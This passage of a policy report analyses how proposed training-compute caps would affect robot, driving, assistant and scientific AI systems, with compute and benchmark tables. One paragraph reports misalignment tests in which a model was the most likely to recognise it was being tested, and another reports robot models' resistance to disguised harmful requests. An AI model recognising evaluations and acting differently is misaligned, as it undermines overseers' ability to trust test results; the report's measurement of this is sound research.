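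Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robot's arms and hands, while a planning model from the ER (embodied reasoning) series kept track of the job. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general assistant model, as the base of the planning model released in July 2026. It gives no training compute for either model. The base of Gemini Robotics 2.5 is less clear, but the first model in that series was built on Gemini 2.0, so the base is most likely a newer Gemini model.

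If a rule counts the base model's training compute, as Aguirre's and the European Commission's do, almost all of the robot model's total would come from Gemini. If the base model used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, like GPT-4, a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 would forbid the robot model and a cap of 10^27 would allow it. But the total could be close to 10^27. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Google also distilled earlier Flash models from larger ones, and Aguirre's rule would add the larger model's compute to the total.

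A smaller base doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Google DeepMind (2026) also offers Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs on the robot's own computer and is built on Gemma, a family of small open models. Google trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 4 trillion tokens, using about 10^23 FLOP, so a robot model with a base that size would be legal everywhere if only the base counted. But Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, so under Aguirre's rule the small robot model's total would again include the compute used to train a much larger teacher.

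Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the obstacle would instead be the limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the treaty. A 10-billion-parameter robot model would reach that limit after about 120,000 hours of footage at the rate above. Generalist AI reported having 270,000 hours in late 2025, and one pass through all of it would take 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A company could get approval for that much training only if it trained a new model from scratch. The rule would therefore push robot makers away from further training of existing models, which is the method most of them prefer.

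A cap on base models could also leave robots more vulnerable to misuse. Google DeepMind tested how well its models resist harmful requests disguised as normal ones, which someone might use to misuse a robot. Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82% of them, while Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general model, resisted 99.5%. Robot makers who had to keep building on older models would need another way to get that improvement.

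| System | General base model | Training FLOP | Basis | 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo study, fine-tuning only | no | 10^15 | reported | below |
| Waymo study, largest model | no | up to 3 × 10^20 | estimated from parameters and data | below |
| Wayve GAIA-1 | no | 1.6 × 10^22 | estimated from chip time | below |
| Tesla driving software, version 13 | unknown | unknown | cluster size only | no verdict |
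| Prov-GigaPath | no | 9 × 10^21 per pass | estimated from parameters and data | below |
| Breast-screening software in MASAI | unknown | unknown | rough limit only | probably below |
| Robot models of 5–14 billion parameters | often | below 10^24 without the base | estimated from parameters | depends on the base |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | very likely | unknown | no figure for the base | probably **above** if the base counts |

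Self-driving cars can have the same problem as robots. Waymo has published a research model, EMMA, that starts from Gemini and plans a path directly from camera images. If driving companies adopt such models, counting the base model's training compute could put a car's software over a cap that training on driving data alone would never have reached.

### Whether driving and robotics keep gaining from compute

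Driving models seem to improve steadily with compute, at least within the range tested. In Waymo's study, prediction error fell along a power law, meaning that each doubling of compute reduced it by a similar proportion. Baniodeh and colleagues got a better fit when they assumed a floor that error can't go below. They suspect the floor comes partly from their limited data, their overlapping examples and the simple description of the road that the models received, in which case better inputs would lower it.

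Researchers at Nuro, another driving company, found instead that their largest models memorised the training data, and they warned against scaling past a certain point. But Nuro used less than 10^17 FLOP, and Waymo's models kept improving with over a thousand times as much. Wayve's GAIA-1 also improved at generating video across four orders of magnitude of compute.

At a given amount of compute, the best driving model in Waymo's study was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and needed correspondingly more data. For each tenfold increase in compute, the best model size grew about 4.3-fold and the best amount of data about 2.8-fold. If that trend continued to 10^24 FLOP, a driving model would need about 34 times as much data as Waymo used, or 15 million hours. A fleet of 2,500 cars driving 16 hours a day would record nearly that much in a year. Much of the data would show the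 software's own driving instead of a human's, but the recordings of other road users would also be useful. Waymo found that a model learned as much from ten miles of observing other road users as from two or three miles of human demonstration.

The amount of data available therefore won't by itself keep self-driving companies below 10^24 FLOP. The limits of the car's computer may, because it has to plan many times a second. A planner trained with 10^24 FLOP would have some 18 billion parameters, about 150 times as many as Waymo's largest. Developers could train a large model and distil it for the car, but the large model would still have to comply with the cap. Waymo also found that a small model can match a larger one by generating more candidate paths and grouping them, although beyond a certain point the larger model makes better use of the same inference compute. A cap of 10^24 could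 start to hold back self-driving within a few years, whereas 10^27 looks out of reach for a planner trained only on driving.

There is too little evidence to make a similar forecast for robots. *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) combined results from 198 papers and found that performance improved with compute, model size and data. But SemiAnalysis calls it an open question whether scaling will work as well in robotics as it has in language, because robot data is scarce and expensive. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is achieving transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining, and few developers measure it.

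Robot makers may not need ever larger base models either. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), small vision-language models already understand commands and recognise objects well enough, so a new frontier model rarely makes robots much better. If so, a cap that left today's small models available would do little to slow robotics for now. The same essay suggests this could change if frontier models become able to control robots directly or to improve how developers train robots. Past trends in robotics would then underestimate how much progress a cap would prevent.

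## How good an assistant can be trained below each cap

Robot makers and hospitals increasingly build on general-purpose assistants, and many more people use assistants directly, so how much a cap would limit beneficial uses depends heavily on how good an assistant developers could still train. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, and probably under one of 10^26, they could train models about as good as the best public ones of late 2026. Under a cap of 10^25, their models would be perhaps half a year or more behind. For a cap of 10^24, the evidence is thinner and the gap is probably wider, though one small company's results suggest the gap is narrower than it appears from today's small models.

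### The largest training runs

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, extrapolating from what it knew about Grok 3 and using company statements that it describes as often vague. At the usual 30–50% utilisation, that much chip time would yield 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the 5 × 10^26 figure. By either calculation, Grok 4 used more than 10^26 FLOP and less than 10^27.

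| Model | Training FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | scaled up from Grok-3 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | speculative, range 0.5–2 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| GPT-5 (2025) | less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's judgement |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 3.6 × 10^25 | inferred from test scores |
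| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, latest Gemini models | undisclosed | none |

Most of the older figures come from Epoch AI's list of models over 10^25 FLOP, which had 33 entries in mid-2025. Another 22 models might have belonged on it. Some of the figures are inferred from test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, an error to expect when a developer uses compute efficiently.

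Anthropic seems to be another such case. In December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes post-training. In reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

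Competitors' models may have used more compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish as saying that Anthropic can't see other companies' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for regulating large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs, partly because the 10^26 threshold misses capable models.

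No public estimate puts any model above 10^27 FLOP, but such a model may exist. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training compute would have grown from Grok 4's level in July 2025 to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by now. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could reach 10^27 FLOP in about three weeks at 40% utilisation.

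Developers have had reasons to leave that trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for its first large training run if OpenAI had kept scaling as it did with earlier GPT models. OpenAI instead took a smaller model and gave it as much post-training as it could in the time available. Epoch AI attributes this choice to competition. Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding, and post-training requires good data and a lot of testing, which takes more compute on a larger model.

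### The size of model each cap allows

Developers choose a model's size with the help of scaling laws, formulas that predict how its error falls as parameters, data and compute increase. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, treats them mainly as a guide to dividing a compute budget between parameters and data. The best-known rule, from Google DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. If N is the number of parameters, the usual formula becomes:

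training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, N is the square root of 10^24 / 120, or about 91 billion parameters, with 1.8 trillion tokens. Each tenfold increase in the cap multiplies both numbers by about 3.2.

| Cap | Dense model, 20 tokens per parameter | Active parameters if trained on 33 trillion tokens | Mixture-of-experts model with DeepSeek-V3's proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
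| 10^24 | 91 billion, 1.8 trillion tokens | 5 billion | 390 billion stored, 21 billion active, 8 trillion tokens |
| 10^25 | 289 billion, 5.8 trillion tokens | 51 billion | 1.2 trillion stored, 68 billion active, 25 trillion tokens |
| 10^26 | 913 billion, 18 trillion tokens | 505 billion | 3.9 trillion stored, 215 billion active, 78 trillion tokens |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion, 58 trillion tokens | 5.1 trillion | 12 trillion stored, 680 billion active, 250 trillion tokens |

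Few developers now follow the 20-token rule, which gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A dense model with 91 billion parameters needs about 180 billion FLOP for each token it reads or writes. Processing 10 trillion tokens for its users would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice as much as training it. A model with 5 billion parameters would need about 10^23 FLOP to process the same number of tokens.

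So developers train smaller models for much longer than the rule recommends. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, which is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Smaller models also need less compute for reinforcement learning, because most of that compute is used to generate attempts at tasks.

A cap would limit the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it, so a developer close to the limit could get a better model by making it larger, training it on less data and accepting higher running costs. A cap would therefore allow better assistants than today's small models suggest.

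Mixture-of-experts designs fit more parameters under each cap. DeepSeek-V3 stores 18 parameters for each one that is active on a given token, and only active parameters use compute. The last column of the table keeps that ratio and assumes 20 tokens per stored parameter, close to DeepSeek-V3's 22. Under the lowest cap, such a model could store 390 billion parameters, four times as many as a dense model, and train on four times as much text. It would not perform as well as a dense model of the same size, because an inactive parameter contributes less than an active one, but the extra storage helps it remember facts. At the two higher caps, the design would need more text than any open model below has used, so developers would have to repeat data, use AI-written text or make more of the network active.

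### Models near the two lower caps

MIRI compares its threshold with two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Magic, a small AI company, published a more recent comparison in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It estimated the compute of several leading open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and of two of its own. It also tested many models on 400 unpublished competition maths problems, which were harder than those in AIME, a well-known American contest for school students. Each model's score is based on the problems it solved on the first try.

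| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic V5, smaller run | undisclosed | undisclosed | 1.6 × 10^23 | 31% |
| Magic V5, larger run | undisclosed | undisclosed | 1.6 × 10^24 | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.6 × 10^24 | no score |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | no score |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | 27% |
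| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 65% |
| Claude 5.1 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro probably exceeds a cap of 10^25 FLOP, although Magic estimated that it was just under, using the usual formula, which leaves out attention. Counting attention raised DeepSeek-V3's compute per token by about an eighth. The same correction would put V4 Pro at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, before any post-training. Its developers could have stayed under the cap by ending training a little earlier.

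Every open-weight model in the table is over 10^24 FLOP. Magic's smaller model, the smallest Llama 3 and Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 are below that level, at around 10^23 FLOP. Many small models, including some in Alibaba's Qwen family, have no published figure for total training compute, but the size table can be used to check them roughly. A model trained on around 33 trillion tokens is under the 10^24 cap only if it has no more than about 5 billion active parameters.

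Magic's smaller model is the strongest evidence of how capable a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could be. Magic compared base models, before post-training, by how well they predict unseen text, measured in bits per byte (lower is better). On private code, the smaller model and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 0.202, although V4 Pro used about 60 times as much compute. Magic's model was better on computer science papers (0.425 against 0.437) and slightly worse on physics (0.431 against 0.422) and maths papers (0.367 against 0.354). Training it cost about half a million dollars and training the larger model cost about $4 million, so Magic paid two to three times MIRI's estimate per FLOP.

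Predicting text well doesn't make a model a good assistant, though. Magic's smaller model solved less than half as many of the maths problems as V4 Pro. That score probably understates what the model could do, because Magic gave it only a short round of reinforcement learning and presumes that the other developers used orders of magnitude more.

The larger Magic model scored higher than V4 Pro with a sixth of the compute. Magic used the same methods for both of its models, so comparing them gives a rough idea of the cap's effect. A straight line between their scores, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives about 63% at 10^24 FLOP, which is close to V4 Pro's score. A line through two points is a crude estimate, though, and a company trying to build coding agents has good reason to do well at competition maths.

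Data from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also show how much post-training matters. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed comparing developers by how well their base models predict text, and published OpenAI's scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objected that this measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning. He compared the measure with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

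| Model | Prediction error of the base model (lower is better) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost equally good base models, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, mainly because of reinforcement learning. It also beats GPT-4.5, which has a better base model. A developer under a cap could use the same approach if the reinforcement learning fits within the limit. Some of it may take little compute. Magic's larger model scored above 90% on the 2026 AIME after reinforcement learning that used only 0.2% as much compute as the first training run.

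An assistant trained from a small base model with a lot of reinforcement learning may be less reliable. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four models that went through post-training at the same time. 机器之心 reports that larger models had lower scores, which are better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan regards this result as preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test.

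### The lag in months

The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a difference in scores can be converted into time. On Anthropic's version of the index, the best public score rose faster, by roughly 20 points a year, from 149 for o3 in April 2025 to 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 in autumn 2026.

For a cap of 10^26 FLOP, we compare Fable 5.2 with the best model below the cap. If that is Claude Opus 5.5, with 177.4 points, the gap is 2 points, or one to two months. If Nesov is right that Opus 5.5 probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the best model below the cap would be an earlier Claude and the gap would be wider. The gap should narrow again if Kaplan is right that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run.

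His forecast assumes that the rest of a developer's computing is unrestricted. Kaplan stresses that experiments, reinforcement learning and AI-written training data still need huge amounts of compute. Aguirre's counting rule adds the compute used to train any model that wrote the data, so a Claude model could be well over 10^26 FLOP by his count even if it is under that by Anthropic's.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has the closest measurement for a cap of 10^25 FLOP. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of 6–7 months earlier. Epoch AI compared models by openness rather than compute, and GLM-5.3 could be on either side of 10^25. But the open models that Magic counted all used between 2.6 and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the best open model is a reasonable stand-in for what developers can achieve at that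 level. The lag may be longer in other fields. On Magic's maths problems, GLM-5.3 scored 45% and V4 Pro scored 65%.

The gap at 10^24 is harder to measure, but is probably no more than about two years. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it presented as a match for OpenAI's o1, whose full version was then a month old. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, a model as good as R1 would now need about 5 × 10^23 FLOP and would be legal. On AECI, o1 is 37 points behind Fable 5.2, which is a little under two years of progress at the recent rate. Magic's results suggest that a well-trained model under the cap could be considerably closer to Fable 5.2 than o1 is, at least in maths.

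Comparing caps is less informative for long tasks done with little supervision, because even the best models still fall short. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were given real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A model under the lowest cap would fall further short. Magic, for example, is only now starting to scale up training for long tasks.

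### How much small models owe to larger ones

All these comparisons take small models as they are, but some of the models, including Gemma 3, owe part of their quality to distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the output of a "teacher" model. Ordinary text contains only the word that came next, while a teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word, so the student also learns which alternatives were nearly right. The developer can instead train the student on full answers, including reasoning, that the teacher has written.

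If small models were good only because they were trained on the outputs of larger ones, a cap would do more damage than you would expect from their own training compute, because small models would stop improving once nobody could train better large ones.

Two cases suggest that a good assistant can be trained without a larger teacher model. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained without any larger or more expensive model. It scores 130 on AECI, three points more than GPT-4o, and took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it would be legal under a cap of 10^26 FLOP but not under one of 10^25. The second case is Magic's models, whose reinforcement learning started directly from the base model, with no distillation and no training on example answers. The larger one still outscored DeepSeek V4 Pro in maths.

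Maths is well suited to training without a teacher, though, because a computer can check the final answer and a model can learn from its own attempts. Tactful emails and clear explanations of a diagnosis have no such check, so a good teacher probably helps more with those. Magic also doesn't rule out that its base models learned from AI-written text, which is now common on the web. To find out how much a teacher improved a particular small model, a developer would have to train the model twice, with and without the teacher, using the same data and compute.

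In any case, a cap on new training wouldn't necessarily remove the teachers. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, people could keep using existing models, including as teachers. Having DeepSeek V4 Pro write a trillion tokens of practice text would take about 10^23 FLOP:

2 × (49 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 10^23 FLOP

On the most natural reading of the treaty, this wouldn't count as training. A new model of up to 10^24 FLOP could then learn from that text if the inspectors approved. The best teachers are closed models, whose owners could refuse to allow it, but developers no longer control the open-weight models they have released. Students could keep catching up with the teachers that existed when the treaty began. To go much further, they would need reinforcement learning, better data or better algorithms.

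Other proposals treat teachers more strictly. Miotti's 2023 treaty would ban existing models above 10^24 FLOP, including every open-weight model in Magic's comparison, leaving only weaker teachers. Aguirre's rule adds the teacher's compute to the student's. Under his cap of 10^27 FLOP, a student could learn from Grok 4, but under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, it could not learn even from GPT-4.

### Everyday uses under each cap

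Developers mostly publish results for difficult maths and code, so any estimate of what smaller models can do for ordinary users has to rely on those tests and on older assistants.

A model under 10^24 FLOP should be able to handle tasks in which the user supplies the material, such as summarising a letter, translating it, correcting its grammar or answering questions about it. It could probably also help with school maths and short programs, since Magic's smaller model solves nearly a third of problems that are harder than AIME's. It would be weaker at recalling facts, because a small network has less room to store them and developers have to choose what to prioritise. Magic chose code and AI research over famous people, local news and sport. Web search can make up for some of this without adding to training compute. Such a model would be a poor choice for medical or legal questions without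 a source to check, or for a programming job that takes hours.

Assistants trained under a cap of 10^25 could do most of what people used assistants for until recently. GPT-4 took about twice that much compute, but developers have since learned to train better models with less. A model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, trained with slightly less compute to fit under the cap, could explain a difficult subject, draft long documents and help a programmer throughout a project. Users would notice the difference from larger models mainly on the hardest problems and in long tasks that they want to hand over completely. On Magic's maths questions, for example, V4 Pro fails about a third, while GPT-6 Astra fails none.

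Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, users would lose little or nothing that current assistants offer, depending on which Claude models exceed it. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, every assistant with a public compute estimate would remain legal if only the compute for its own training counted. Current assistants can't replace an employee at Epoch AI, even without a cap.

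## Scientific and medical systems built on general language models

Scientists and doctors increasingly use systems in which a general model proposes answers and something else checks them. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid training nearly all of the general models described below. The benefits of these systems would be lost only if smaller models couldn't do the same job. There is fairly good evidence that smaller models could handle medical consultations and many optimisation problems, but none yet that they could solve the open mathematical problems that AI solved in late 2026.

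### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on problems whose answers a computer can score. One example is packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The user writes a scoring program that adds up the radii and checks that no circles overlap. The user also describes the problem in words and supplies a simple program that finds a poor arrangement.

AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*. It picks a program from its database and gives a language model the program, the program's score and some earlier attempts. The model suggests edits to the code. AlphaEvolve applies them, runs the new program, scores the result and stores it. Programs with high scores are more likely to be picked again, so the database gradually improves.

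For most mathematical problems, each program searches for an answer instead of stating one directly. It gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement found so far. One reply from the language model can start a search through millions of candidates, with ordinary code doing most of the searching. This is one reason to think a weaker model might be good enough.

The scoring program protects against the model's mistakes but also limits what AlphaEvolve can do. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need laboratory experiments. Even when a computer can score the answers, specifying what counts as a good one can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

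AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this kind dated from 1969 and needed 49. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On a power-grid planning problem, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to make its atomic models run about four times faster. In these cases, a large general model improved small specialised ones, and people can keep using the improved versions without running the general model again.

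The original AlphaEvolve used two general models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for most suggestions and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Google hasn't published the training compute of either. Epoch AI puts Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so Gemini 2.0 Pro probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. But AlphaEvolve doesn't depend on a particular model. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, customers can choose among Gemini models and set how often AlphaEvolve calls each one.

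### AlphaEvolve with smaller models

The most direct way to test whether a system needs a large model is to substitute a smaller one and keep everything else the same. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. They compared a strong model with a much smaller one that cost about a thirtieth as much per word of output.

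On a fairly easy problem, the small model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same result, but it was still the cheapest way to beat the published record, at a few dollars in total. The harder problem concerned Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The small model never found the most elaborate constructions for this problem. Georgiev and colleagues also found that a mixture of models could do better than the strong model alone, probably because the weaker one contributed different approaches.

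Novikov and colleagues made a similar comparison on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Using only small models gave worse results, according to Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of their paper. Neither comparison includes the models' training compute, and a small model at Google could still have been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a single open model with 8 billion parameters and improved on AlphaEvolve's results for two problems.

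| System | General models | Circle packing (higher is better) | Autocorrelation problem (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | none | 2.634 | 1.5098 |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | 2.635863 | 1.503164 |
| ShinkaEvolve | six closed models | 2.635983 | not reported |
| ThetaEvolve | one open 8-billion-parameter model | 2.635983 | 1.503133 |

ThetaEvolve's model is too large to be an example for the lowest cap. DeepSeek made it by further training Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens:

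6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

It was also trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Even if we include the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train R1, the total is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under a cap of 10^25.

Wang and colleagues made up for the model's small size by using more computation on each problem. In some runs, they also kept training the model on its own attempts with reinforcement learning. Each training step used 512 answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Writing the answers and learning from them takes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, so a step takes at most 5 × 10^17 FLOP. A thousand steps would take at most 5 × 10^20 FLOP, too little to need permission under any proposal. For circle packing, the model beat AlphaEvolve even without this extra training.

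Other open versions also did well. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which tested open-weight models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *Squeeze Evolve* (2026) came close to the best circle-packing scores with gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. OpenAI says gpt-oss-20B took almost ten times less chip time to train than gpt-oss-120B. Given MIRI's figure for the larger model, that implies a little over 5 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller. But gpt-oss-120B is well over the lowest cap, and nobody has reported the same score with gpt-oss-20B alone.

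These replications are imperfect evidence. Circle packing has become a standard exercise, and ThetaEvolve's improvement over AlphaEvolve is only 0.005%. The later groups also knew from AlphaEvolve which problems still had room for improvement. The replications still show that a model trained with under 10^25 FLOP can do this kind of optimisation, and make it plausible that one trained with under 10^24 could. They are much weaker evidence about problems like Nikodym sets, where the small model failed.

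### Research agents in biology

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025), works on questions whose answers a computer can't score. A scientist states a goal, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a certain cancer. Several copies of Gemini 2.0 then work on it in different roles. One searches the literature and writes hypotheses, and another reviews them. A third compares pairs of hypotheses through debate and ranks them with Elo ratings, as in chess. A fourth combines and rewrites the winners, and the cycle repeats. The scientist then tests the best ideas in the laboratory.

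In one test, the system suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, and several slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In another, it took two days to propose how a family of genetic elements spreads between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had spent about a decade reaching the same explanation and hadn't yet published it. But the system had access to a paper the team published in 2023, which contained an important part of the answer.

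Gottweis and colleagues found that the Elo ratings kept rising as the system used more computation on a question. This suggests that inference compute could partly replace training compute, but the evidence is weak because Gemini both wrote and judged the output. They also didn't test the system with a much smaller model, which would probably be worse at connecting facts from distant fields.

Some research agents use domain-specific models as tools. In the Virtual Lab, which Swanson, Wu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o act as a research team, with a lead scientist, specialists and a critic. Their task was to adapt nanobodies, small antibody fragments, to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents chose to use an ESM protein language model to suggest mutations, then a version of AlphaFold to predict how each nanobody would bind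 to the virus, and finally conventional software to estimate the strength of the bond. The researchers made 92 of the designs in the laboratory. More than 90% were soluble and easy to produce, and two bound better to recent variants.

The specialised models in this system are well under every proposed cap, so only GPT-4o might exceed one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but developers have since matched it with much less. It scores well below o1 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and developers can probably now train a model about as good as o1 with less than 10^24 FLOP. A model permitted under the caps could therefore plausibly replace GPT-4o, although nobody seems to have repeated the nanobody work with one.

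A newer example is GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences. Researchers used thousands of agents based on it to analyse existing data from millions of mouse brain cells, as Newsroom America reports in *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). In 32 minutes, the agents connected the effects of disrupting particular genes with published research and suggested mechanisms for scientists to test. No one has published a figure for the model's training compute or a comparison with a smaller model.

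### The mathematics results of 2026

The most impressive results are in mathematics, the field with the least information about compute. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them, OpenAI's release included a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. By the time Leech et al. wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

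Later that month, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, is that waves that come to a sharp focus stay focused only briefly, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than when the focus is sharpest. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that the model found the proof on 18 October and that OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. The main new idea was an auxiliary differential equation. The proof also settles the Kakeya and Stein restriction conjectures in every dimension.

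Anthropic's models have produced results of similar importance. On 20 November, its employee Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. On 2 December, the company published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a generalisation of ordinary space) must map some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal Claude research model constructed an operator that doesn't. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) independently rebuilt the Lean proof, which passed checks by three separate programs.

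djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, which is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which might seem easiest for a machine to find, made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300.

None of the models behind these results has a published figure for training compute. Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 releases used less than 10^26 FLOP, but that statement doesn't cover the internal models that solved the two problems above. OpenAI gives no comparable figure.

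More is known about inference. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in the October release took between 1 and 20 million tokens, at a cost of roughly $100 to $1,000. An earlier set of ten results, from an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model, took about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. If the October model uses 500 billion parameters per token, which is only a guess, 20 million tokens would take:

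2 × (500 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^6) = 2 × 10^19 FLOP

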